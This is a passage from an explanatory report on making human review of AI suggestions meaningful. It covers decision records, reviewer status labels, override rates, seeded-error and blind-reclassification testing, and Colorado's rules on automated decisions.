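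Something similar could happen in a compliance office. Whether an incident is reportable may depend on when the firm "became aware" of it, or whether a contractor counts as "outside the firm". If the AI has already settled those questions in its summary, the officer can decide herself whether to report the incident and still have little influence on the result. As Cornelißen points out, a review that looks only for errors won't find such choices, because they aren't wrong.

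The agent did seem to help with the rest of the work. IT之家 reports that 6% of analyses done with it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the 61 analysts were not assigned to these groups at random, because 11 chose to work without the agent. The percentages are therefore about three flawed analyses out of 50 and six out of 11, and those 11 analysts may have been less skilled or less committed to the task. Still, the gap is large enough that an office shouldn't take away a useful assistant just to make its staff's judgement more independent. It could keep the agent for searching and calculating, and ask staff to settle the contestable questions before they see the agent's answers.

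### How much a written reason proves

If the AI supplied the wording of a reason, the reason is weak evidence that the officer thought independently. She may still have read the whole file, agreed with the AI and kept its sentence because it was accurate.

Asking a reviewer how much she relied on the AI's suggestion may not give an accurate answer. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price influenced them as much as it influenced the students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes from the Anthropic trial that asking people how much they relied on AI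 gives an incomplete picture.

A reason is better evidence if the officer wrote it before seeing the AI's answer, or if it includes a relevant fact from the file that the AI did not mention. The office can check this only if it has kept the AI's text and a record of when the officer saw it.

### What to record

Software can fill in most of the fields below without any work from the officer.

| Field | What to store | Who fills it in |
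|---|---|---|
| AI answer and version | The answer, its reason and confidence, the model's version, and the version of the instructions it received | Software |
| What the officer saw, and when | Every suggestion, summary, highlight or probability on her screen, with the time it appeared | Software |
| View formed beforehand | Her answer before she saw the AI's, or "none recorded" | Officer |
| Sources opened | Each document she opened, and when | Software |
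| Final answer | The classification, with her name and the time | Officer |
| Grounds | The deciding facts, the part of the rule that applies, and any choice between defensible readings | Officer |
| Status | How the office reached the answer | Software, from the other fields |

Recording the version matters because models and instructions change. If the office finds in September that the AI has been misreading one reporting condition since an update in June, it can pull out the affected records and have someone classify them again. Without the version, it would have to search every record or guess from the date. Corrections should be added as new entries so that the original answer remains.

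The list of opened sources is better evidence of a poor review than of a good one. If the officer never opened the email, she can't have weighed its contents, but even if she opened it, she may have looked at it for only two seconds.

The recorded grounds should be specific enough for someone to challenge. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises comments that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed in October 2026 on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions. In her example, a job applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If he learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience when the job required twelve, he can dispute the count, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

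Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it, and asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered. Colorado has not adopted these proposals as requirements. The distinction is useful for any office, which should record the AI's explanation and the officer's grounds in separate fields. If the software copies the explanation into the grounds field, nobody can tell the two apart later.

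Turner holds his own work to a standard that suits contestable questions. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change its conclusions. An officer could record this in one line, such as "Treated the contractor as outside the firm; otherwise not reportable". Cornelißen also suggests noting which alternatives the AI proposed and which the person examined.

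### Status labels

The software should apply one of four labels:

- *Automatic*: no person decided the case.
- *Confirmed*: an officer accepted the AI's answer after seeing it.
- *Changed after AI advice*: an officer saw the AI's answer and rejected it, or revised her own answer because of it.
- *Independently determined*: an officer entered her answer before seeing the AI's and kept it.

Officers shouldn't choose the label themselves. Most would probably prefer "independently determined", and some would sincerely believe it was accurate. In the Anthropic trial, few analysts mentioned the agent even when repeating its arguments.

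"Independently determined" means that the officer decided before seeing the AI's answer, but she may not have examined the file. An officer who knows that the AI answers "No" nine times out of ten can enter "No" without reading anything. The label also shouldn't apply if she first read an AI summary that answered the question. If the office wants to use these records to test the AI, it should check that the officer opened the relevant documents and saw only the original file before deciding.

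Old records won't have the information needed to assign any of these labels. The office should mark those records "unknown" and keep them out of its tests, even if each one has a reviewer's name.

### One incident recorded two ways

In this invented case, a firm's rule is that a disclosure of personal data is reportable unless the recipient cannot read the data. An employee emails a spreadsheet with the details of 212 customers to the wrong supplier. The AI answers "No" because the employee recalled the email. The recall failed and the supplier opened the message, but the spreadsheet was encrypted and the employee never sent the password.

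| Field | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and version | Missing | "No", 91%: "The email was recalled promptly and no risk to customers was identified." Model 3.2, instructions of 4 May |
| What the officer saw, and when | Missing | Original file from 10:36; AI answer and reason at 10:41 |
| View formed beforehand | Missing | "No", entered at 10:40 |
| Sources opened | Missing | Incident record, email, IT log |
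| Final answer | "No" | "No", J. Osei, 12 May, 10:42 |
| Grounds | "The email was recalled promptly and no risk to customers was identified." | "Recall failed and supplier opened the email. Spreadsheet encrypted; IT log shows password never sent. Exempt because recipient can't read the data." |
| Status | "Reviewed by J. Osei, 12 May, 10:42" | Independently determined |

Both records have the right answer, so a check of the answers alone would pass both, but the poor record gives a false reason. An officer who used it as a precedent might conclude that recalled emails aren't reportable, and a model trained on it might learn the same rule. Either could then wrongly clear a misdirected spreadsheet that wasn't encrypted.

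The good record also makes the decision easier to correct. If the employee admits in June that he gave the supplier the password by phone, anyone who reads the grounds can see that the exemption no longer applies. Nothing in the poor record suggests that the password matters.

### Time and surveillance

By the earlier estimates, an officer takes about a minute to record a view beforehand and thirty seconds to write short grounds, or 25 hours for 1,000 incidents. If the office classifies the low and high bands in the earlier example automatically, officers need to do this only for the 200 incidents in the middle band, which takes five hours. For routine cases that people still confirm, the office could keep the software's log of every record and ask for grounds on a random tenth.

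The log takes none of the officers' time, but it records in detail how they work. A manager could use it to rank them by how many seconds they spend on each email. Officers would then have a reason to open every attachment and leave it on the screen while they did something else, and the office would soon learn very little from the list of opened sources.

The office can use the same log without ranking officers. If officers open the email in only 30% of the cases where it matters, the office needs to know, and team totals can show this. A supervisor can open an individual log when investigating an error or discussing a sampled decision. The office should tell staff about these uses, restrict who can see the logs, and delete the detailed timings once it no longer needs them. No study in this report has tested how such monitoring affects reviewers, so the office should watch for changes in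 their behaviour after introducing the log.

### Blame without the power to disagree

Better records also make it easier to blame the reviewer. Suppose someone discovers a wrong "No" after six months, and the log shows that Osei confirmed it in 80 seconds without opening the email. That would look like negligence even if she was one of the three overloaded reviewers in the earlier example, who had only about 85 seconds for each incident.

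The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap" in science, where heavy reliance on AI may leave no human clearly responsible for harm. An office with a compulsory "Reviewed by" field has the opposite problem, since it can always name a reviewer, even one who could not have prevented the error.

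To judge fairly whether Osei was at fault, an investigator needs to know how many cases she had that day, whether the relevant documents were available to her, and whether she could reject the AI's answer without a supervisor's approval. The office can store these facts once per shift or per version of the procedure rather than in every record. It should also record when officers ask for more time or warn that the AI keeps making a certain mistake, and how their managers respond. Thornhill wants reviewers to have the authority to change a decision, and the file should not name an officer without that authority as the person who decided.

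The record should also name the person who approved the setup, including the AI's version, the confidence thresholds and the number of cases per officer. If the AI misreads a rule in 300 records and officers with 85 seconds per record confirm most of them, that person has more to explain than any of the officers. When a classification is automatic and no officer checks it, the file should name only the person who approved the setup.

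## Testing whether the review is real

Whoever approved the setup needs to know whether the officers catch the AI's mistakes. The override rate is the easiest figure to obtain, because the software already stores every answer an officer changes. *Overreliance on AI*, a guide from the non-profit group ThinkTech, treats a rate below 5% as a possible sign of rubber-stamping where some disagreement is expected.

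### Two reviewers with the same override rate

In this invented example, Anna and Ben each review the same 1,000 incidents, and the AI gets 80 of them wrong. Anna catches 60% of the wrong suggestions and changes 3% of the right ones. Ben catches 10% of the wrong suggestions and changes about 7.3% of the right ones, perhaps because he overrides the AI whenever a record looks unusual.

| | Anna | Ben |
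|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions corrected | 48 | 8 |
| Right suggestions spoiled | about 28 | about 68 |
| Override rate | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Wrong entries left in the record | about 60 (6%) | about 140 (14%) |

A manager who saw only the override rates would think they were equally careful, but Ben leaves more errors than the AI would have left by itself.

A fixed threshold can also flag good reviewers. If the AI's error rate fell to 2%, Anna would override about 4% of suggestions, and a perfect reviewer would override only 2%. ThinkTech acknowledges that a low override rate may mean the AI is accurate, and suggests comparing the current rate with the rate soon after launch, when reviewers were more vigilant, but that baseline stops being useful once the AI improves.

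*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI-written software, compares the reviewer's override rate with the AI's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a system with known errors isn't reviewing. This is right over many records, but a short run of approvals proves little. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors and never changes a correct answer has a 55% chance of overriding nothing in 100 records.

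A high rate of agreement between reviewers and an AI does not show that the AI influenced them. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but they might have reached many of the same conclusions without it.

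*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail. In a random half of the hearings, the judge saw a recommendation from a formula based mainly on age and criminal history. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge didn't, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

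### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong suggestion that the office places among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. The software added images of guns, knives and bombs to about 3% of the X-rays of real bags. Screeners knew about the testing but not which bags had fake items. When a screener pressed the alarm button, the software revealed whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without it.

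A compliance office could do something similar in four steps.

1. *Collect real mistakes.* The best seeds are closed incidents that the AI got wrong, shown with its original answer and reason. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends having people establish the right answers with enough time, then seeing what reviewers catch under their normal workload.
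2. *Match the mix of errors.* At the emissions experiment's catch rates, 82% for wrong digits and 31% for misapplied rules, a test with equal numbers of each would give about 57%. If nine in ten of the AI's real errors were misapplied rules, the same people would catch only about 36% of them.
3. *Keep the seeds out of the live record.* The office should change the names and dates in the closed incidents, store officers' answers in a separate file, and withdraw a seed before anyone sends a report to the regulator. Planting a wrong suggestion on a live incident is riskier, because a software fault could leave it in the record.
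4. *Tell the officers that testing takes place.* They should know roughly how often seeds appear and what the office will do with the results, but not which incidents are seeds.

If the office has too few real mistakes, it can invent similar ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in financial briefs, including numbers from an earlier period or another company and numbers with two digits swapped. A compliance office could plant the wrong exemption, the wrong date of discovery or a summary that leaves out an attachment.

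The test should also include missing facts, especially if a second AI checks the work. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the missing facts and other errors in AI-drafted messages to patients.

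Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged almost everything could have scored well. An office can avoid this problem by including closed incidents with correct suggestions, or by rechecking the suggestions that officers reject.

### How many seeds are enough

If officers catch a share *c* of *n* seeds, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*)

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeds, their estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 points. With 200 seeds, the margin is half as large. Fifty may be enough for a decision. In the earlier example with a 3% overcorrection rate, reviewers had to catch about 35% of wrong suggestions to break even, and 60% is clearly above that. If they caught only 20 of 50, the true rate could be from 26% to 54%. That range includes the break-even rate, so the office would need more seeds.

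Three officers can properly review 320 incidents in a day. If the office planted seeds at 2% of that number, it would plant about six a day. It would have 50 results in eight working days and 200 in a little over six weeks.

A smaller test can show whether people fail at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether staff understand AI-produced research, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. The chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the failure rate and *n* the number of audits. Such a test is useful for errors that an office can't tolerate, such as a missed serious breach. But officers who miss one serious breach in 20 would still have a 42% chance of passing all 17 audits.

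Judging individuals takes many more seeds. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a first indication of who was better, as long as the tests were hard enough. They recommend higher reliability when the results have consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching it took an average of 214 tests per screener. An officer who saw two seeds each working day would need about five months to complete 214.

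Seeds can also be too easy. At the airport, screeners caught 79% of the real items that testers tried to smuggle through, and a higher share of the fake ones. Screeners who caught more of the fake items also caught more of the real ones, so the score was still useful for comparisons. An office should likewise trust a change in its catch rate more than the rate itself. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest seeds when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

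When an officer misses a planted error, the log of which sources they opened can help explain why. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer that could look up only one line of a company's accounts caught a third of the planted errors, and with nine lookups it caught them all. It corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error, so all its misses came from not looking. People can also read the right passage and misunderstand it, which calls for a different remedy.

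### Having a second person classify without the answer

Seeded errors are artificial, so the office should also look for real ones. In blind reclassification, a second officer classifies a random sample of accepted incidents without seeing the AI's answer or the first officer's. TechDispatch recommends this kind of parallel review where the second person might otherwise favour the first decision.

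Anna and Ben each accepted 924 suggestions. Of these, 32 of Anna's (3.5%) and 72 of Ben's (7.8%) were wrong. If the office samples 300 of each person's accepted suggestions, it should expect about 10 wrong ones from Anna and 23 from Ben.

The second officer will make mistakes too. If she gets 7% of incidents wrong, as the unaided officers did in an earlier example, she will disagree with about 30 of Anna's 300 answers and be wrong in about 20 of those cases. A specialist therefore has to settle the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. Errors that Anna and the second officer share will stay hidden, so the number of Anna's errors found this way is a minimum.

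The specialist should also recheck the 76 suggestions that Anna rejected, which takes about four hours. Suppose he finds that she corrected 48 entries and spoiled 28. The office can then estimate her catch rate on real errors:

errors corrected / (errors corrected + errors missed) = 48 / (48 + 32) = 60%

The 32 missed errors are an estimate from the sample and could be off by about 19 either way, so the true rate could be from 48% to 79%. This estimate is less precise than one from a test with 200 seeded errors, but it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a realistic mistake.

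TechDispatch points out that sampling finds errors only after decisions have taken effect, and can miss problems that affect a small group. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An office that does this has to weight the results to correct for how often it sampled each kind of case, or its overall error rate will look too high.

### Agreement between reviewers who saw the same suggestion

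High agreement between two people reviewing the same suggestions doesn't show that they are reviewing well, though some offices treat it as a measure of quality. Suppose two officers each leave about 81 errors in 1,000 incidents, like the hurried team in the earlier example. If they err independently, they will agree on about 97% of the incidents, including about 65 where both accept a wrong answer. Two officers working without AI, who each get 70 incidents wrong, would agree on only about 87%, even though they make fewer errors.

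Studies of pre-labelled text show that shared suggestions can greatly increase agreement. In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the five people who tagged an excerpt unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when they saw no suggestions, but 38% when the form highlighted those themes in advance. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its labels.

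*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) did not find that suggestions biased experts' annotations in either of the two fields it tested. Experts who saw suggestions agreed with experts who hadn't about as often as the experts without suggestions agreed with one another. An office can make the same comparison. If officers who see the AI's suggestions agree with each other much more than they agree with unassisted officers, the suggestions are probably responsible.

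### Why time on screen is ambiguous

Time on screen had little relation to accuracy in the emissions experiment, and changes in that time can also be misleading. Beck and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. People get faster as they learn a task, so a drop like this doesn't necessarily mean they are taking less care.

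In the tagging experiment, people who saw highlighted themes took 66 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for people who saw none. They also answered an extra question about the suggestions, which may account for the difference, but the longer time didn't mean they were judging more independently. Very short times, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, are more informative because nobody can examine a file that fast.

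### Comparing officers with and without the AI

Neither seeds nor rechecks show whether officers would do better without suggestions. To find out, the office needs a comparison arm, a group of cases that it randomly assigns to officers who work without AI. The software should still run the AI on these cases and store its answers, so the office can compare the AI alone, officers alone and officers with AI.

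The Wisconsin trial compared 948 hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation with 943 in which the judge did not. The recommendation did not change the judge's error rate, and the formula alone tended to do worse than the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also had to deal with missing outcomes, because when a judge required cash bail, nobody could observe how the person would have behaved if released without it. A compliance office has a similar problem with incidents it decides not to report, but random assignment makes a comparison possible. Suppose a large office randomly assigns 10,000 incidents to officers with AI help and 10,000 to officers without it. Later checks confirm that 400 of the reports filed with AI help were required, compared with 460 of those filed without it. Both groups should have started with about the same number of reportable incidents, so the officers with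 AI missed about 60 more. The office can estimate this difference without knowing how many either group missed in total. Even with 20,000 incidents, the margin of error is about 56.

The Wisconsin researchers decided at random, for each hearing, whether to show the AI's suggestion. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that this method can give biased results if people's habits change as they use the AI. An officer who sees suggestions on half her cases may not become as reliant on them as one who sees them on every case, so a trial that shows them on only some cases could underestimate automation bias in daily use. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin data found no sign that one hearing affected the next, but it may have had too few cases to detect an effect. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi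 reviewed dealt with the problem.

One recommended design assigns reviewers, rather than cases, to work with or without the AI. Some reviewers always have the AI, some never do, and the others start or stop using it at different times. This separates the effect of first seeing suggestions from the effect of getting used to them. For example, the AI might raise accuracy by three percentage points at first, while habit later lowers it by four. A one-week pilot would show the gain but miss the later loss, which would leave accuracy one point lower than it was without the AI.

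With five time periods, even the simplest version of this design needs ten reviewers. As a rough substitute, an office with three reviewers could have each one work without the AI in alternate weeks. Habits may carry over from one week to the next, so the office could conclude little from a small difference between the weeks.

### Noticing when the AI or the cases change

A good result in March may not hold in September, because the supplier may update the model, a new kind of incident may appear, or officers may become less careful. The office can't count on its reviewers to report a decline, since most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice that the AI was failing.

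The monthly sample of about 350 incidents that officers classify unaided can be used to detect a rise in the AI's error rate, once a specialist has settled the disagreements between the officers and the AI. At an error rate of 8%, the AI should get about 28 of them wrong. If the office investigates whenever the number reaches 39, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every three or four years. If the error rate doubled to 16%, the number would almost certainly reach 39 within a month. If it rose to 12%, the chance would be roughly 70% in any given month.

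The share of "Yes" answers, the AI's average confidence and the override rate are easier to collect and can give earlier warning of problems. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to look at the incidents, though the override rate doesn't measure how good the review is.

Before switching to a new model, the office should run it silently on cases with known answers. It should also replace the seeds it took from the old model's mistakes, because the new one will probably make different mistakes. A separate practice session can test how officers respond when the AI performs badly. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study by Ohio State University engineers in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses used AI predictions to monitor patients. The engineers recommend testing people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

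### Deciding in advance what a bad result will change

The UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *Human review*, tells organisations to document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance for these tests and to report the results to senior management. Setting the limits beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. A compliance office could use these:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
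| Officers miss many seeds without opening the document that exposes the error | Slow the review by giving each officer fewer incidents, and classify the lowest-risk ones automatically |
| Officers open the document and still miss the error | Send that kind of incident to a specialist, and train officers on the rule |
| Review fails the break-even condition, even after the office weights errors by harm | Classify automatically and label the records accordingly |
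| Officers make fewer harmful errors without the AI | Return to human-determined classification |
| The AI's errors exceed the monthly limit | Use human-determined classification for the affected incidents until the office finds the cause |

The office should wait to act on most of these results until the margin of error leaves little doubt. If the AI starts missing serious breaches, the office should act at once and collect more data afterwards.

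The ICO suggests returning to manual review when automated decisions miss their targets, and agreeing how long this will last while developers fix the system. This requires spare capacity. The three officers in the earlier example could classify only 360 of the 600 daily incidents by hand, so the office needs to decide in advance which incidents can wait and who else can help.

### Deception, trust and cost

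Seeding means showing officers answers that the office knows are wrong. The ICO lists a form of it, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful. Telling officers about the programme removes most of the deception, but ThinkTech warns that people who know about a test may behave differently. A single test may therefore overstate how well officers usually check answers. If the office seeds wrong answers all year, any extra care officers take becomes part of the normal review.

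Planted errors can also make the AI seem less accurate than it is. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the office plants errors in another 2% of suggestions, officers will see about three times as many errors as the AI makes. They may catch more real errors because errors are no longer so rare, but they may also reject more right answers. The office should tell officers afterwards which errors it planted, and measure how often they reject right answers as well as how often they catch errors.

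Staff may reasonably fear that managers will use the results against them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but an office that uses only a few seeds per officer would often be penalising people for bad luck. It is fairer to publish team results and discuss missed seeds with the officers concerned, as the airport did after its smuggling tests. If everyone misses the same seed, the rule or the form is probably at fault.

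For the office that reviews 320 incidents a day, a full round of tests might take 67 hours a quarter. This includes 33 hours to prepare 200 seeds at ten minutes each, 10 hours to review them, 15 hours for 300 blind reclassifications and 9 hours of a specialist's time. Testing would add about 7% to the roughly 1,000 hours a quarter that officers spend on review. A comparison arm would take more time, because some officers would have to work without the AI for weeks. An office that can't spare the time for all this could start with 50 seeds. They take about 11 hours to prepare and review, and are enough to tell a team of Annas from a team of Bens.

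## Meeting the legal tests for human involvement

Some laws treat a decision differently depending on whether a person or a machine made it, and a reviewer's name in the record doesn't prove that a person did. Most of these laws protect people whose job, loan or benefit depends on the decision. They rarely apply to the compliance officer's "Reportable?" field, because it concerns an incident rather than someone's application.

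An invented case shows how the rules differ. A delivery company with several thousand employees recruits drivers in Colorado, California, Germany and Britain. Applicants must have held a driving licence for two years. The AI pre-fills "Not eligible" for one applicant because it used the date he renewed his licence instead of the date he first got it. A scan in his file shows the right date. The clerk who reviews the answer is allowed to change it, but she has 20 seconds per application and confirms it without opening the scan.

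### What Colorado's law covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce a score, classification, recommendation or similar output that helps someone make a decision about a person. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services.

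A company's duties depend on whether the AI's output "materially influenced" the decision, meaning that it was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for example by ranking or classifying people. If so, the company must tell people that it uses such a tool. When the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer a "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. It must also keep records for three years.

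None of this requires a person to make the original decision. The delivery company could let the AI reject applicants automatically as long as it gave the notices and offered the reviews.

The law excludes tools that only summarise, organise or present information for a person. A company might argue that this exclusion applies to an AI summary saying "licence held for 14 months", even though that sentence would almost decide the driver's case. The argument could fail, because the exclusion doesn't apply to inferences that materially influence the outcome. The law also exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in employment matters. These organisations include health insurers, so a batch review of claims like Cigna's would seem to be exempt.

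### When a company has to prove that its review was real

The Colorado Attorney General's office filed a draft of the detailed rules on 11 August 2026 and took comments until 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It adopted the rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters that quotes them at length.

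The rules presume that an AI's output materially influenced a decision if it ranked, scored or classified a person, or made a recommendation about them, and the company reviewed it before or during the decision. To rebut this, the company needs evidence about the person who decided. It should show that this person:

- independently analysed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
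- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the company has decided against the AI's output also counts. An office should treat this evidence carefully, because people can often disagree with an AI and judge poorly when they do, as Ben did in the earlier example.

Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal." He adds that in 20 years in the industry he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had reached a decision, and that employers measured only how fast recruiters worked.

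### The hiring example in the rules

In an example from the adopted rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The score "is still presumed to have had a Material Influence" because the manager saw it while deciding. The manager can probably rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the manager has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

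Many employers take an approach between the two, using the AI to decide whom to interview. In an example from the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer uses AI to pick 10 interviewees from 87 applicants. Notes from ten thorough interviews would show that a person chose among the ten, but would provide no evidence about the other 77, whom nobody at the company had assessed. The draft requires the employer to notify all 77.

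The delivery company's clerk had the authority to change the AI's answer, and she may know the licence rule well. But she looked only at that answer, and 20 seconds is hardly enough to open a scan and read it. The company therefore can't rebut the presumption, so the tool is covered. That doesn't make the refusal illegal, but the company owes the driver an explanation and probably a review.

A company may decide that the presumption isn't worth rebutting. Suppose it rejects 1,000 applicants. Analyzing each application independently for three minutes would take 50 hours. If the company instead accepts that the law applies, and 5% of them (the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal) ask for a review, half-hour reviews would take 25 hours. Software could send most of the notices. The company would save time and comply with the law, but any qualified driver who didn't ask for a review would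 stay rejected.

### Reviews that the applicant requests

The explanation may take 30 days to reach the driver. If he then asks for a review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, so he could wait two and a half months for a result, by which time someone else may have the job. The company has 15 days to answer a request for more information about the tool. Under the August draft, companies were to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible", which is easier when it means delaying an eviction than when it means holding a job open.

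For a human review to be legally meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the available, relevant primary evidence, be trained for the task, and understand the tool's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output". This comes close to prohibiting automation bias, but it is hard to enforce in a single case because a reviewer who agrees after reading the file gives the same answer as one who agrees by default. Evidence would have to come from what the reviewer opened and wrote, or from tests of how often the team catches the tool's wrong answers.

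Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in these reviews. The company therefore can't ask a second model whether the first was right, and the reviewer is responsible for finding the scan. But the ban doesn't make the review independent. A reviewer who knows the company has already refused the driver is checking an existing answer, as clerks do in dependent verification, and may miss errors for the same reasons. The company could reduce this risk by having the reviewer assess the original file before seeing the first decision.

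The ban also has a drawback, since some tools help people find evidence, as the one for court filings did. A company might still be able to use a search tool or a translator, because the law's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes software that only organises or presents information for human review. It is uncertain whether the Attorney General would accept this reading in a requested review.

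The August draft set out further conditions, but the office revised the rules at least twice before November, so a company should check these conditions against the adopted text. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers may not steer or retaliate against the reviewer. The company must record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification. The reasons it gives an applicant must refer to that applicant's own evidence and may not merely describe how the tool works in general.

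One example in that draft sets a much lower standard. A shopper applies for a store's credit card, the AI refuses her application, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked as intended and that her credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This review would catch a software fault, but it would miss a credit score based on someone else's debts, because the system would still have worked as intended. The shopper would have to raise that error herself, and under the draft the reviewer would then be expected to look at her evidence.

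Companies can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. Under the August draft, they would weigh seven factors, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. A company that refused would have to prove with specific evidence that the review wasn't commercially reasonable. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable when someone faced the severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, with housing as its example. It is less clear that one driving job would qualify.

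### Objections from business and civil society

Business groups objected to the timetable. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, warned in September that companies might have as little as two months to build a review function with qualified reviewers, training and documentation. Companies got 43 days between adoption and the start date. At the hearing on 26 October, groups from technology, banking and other industries also raised possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The objection about time is strong, because a company can write a notice in six weeks but can't easily hire and train reviewers who are able to disagree with the AI.

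CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, argued that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's, where a tool must replace or substantially replace human decision-making to be covered. The lower threshold covers many tools that play a modest part in decisions. It also means companies have much less to gain legally from adding a person who only presses "Confirm".

The October draft applied the presumption when the reviewer had seen the AI's output and made a decision consistent with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the AI would fall under the presumption, so the rule would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to review cases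 at all.

The first half of that argument is right, because agreement is weak evidence of influence. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge's decisions usually matched the formula's recommendation even when the judge hadn't seen it. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the company can record what the clerk opened, which the applicant can't know. The presumption also seems to give companies a reason to review cases properly, because those that can prove they do so avoid the duties that apply to covered tools.

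In the adopted rules' hiring example, the presumption applies if the manager sees the score. The Chamber had asked the office to replace the condition about consistent outcomes with a narrower test.

Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, filed comments jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in October 2026. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that, under many of the proposed provisions, companies using these tools could still escape responsibility for harm. The store-card example supports her concern, because a company that designs a bad threshold could repeatedly confirm that the threshold was working.

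### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only Colorado's Attorney General can enforce the law, which gives applicants no new right to sue. If the Attorney General thinks a company can fix a violation, the company has 60 days to do so after receiving notice, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This 60-day provision expires in 2030.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law that Senate Bill 26-189 has since replaced in April 2026, and that enforcement is suspended. Staney reports that a court order keeps the suspension in place until two weeks after the judge rules. The 60 days are added to that, so a company that made a correctable mistake would probably have more than ten weeks between the ruling and any action against it. In early December the rules were adopted but not yet final.

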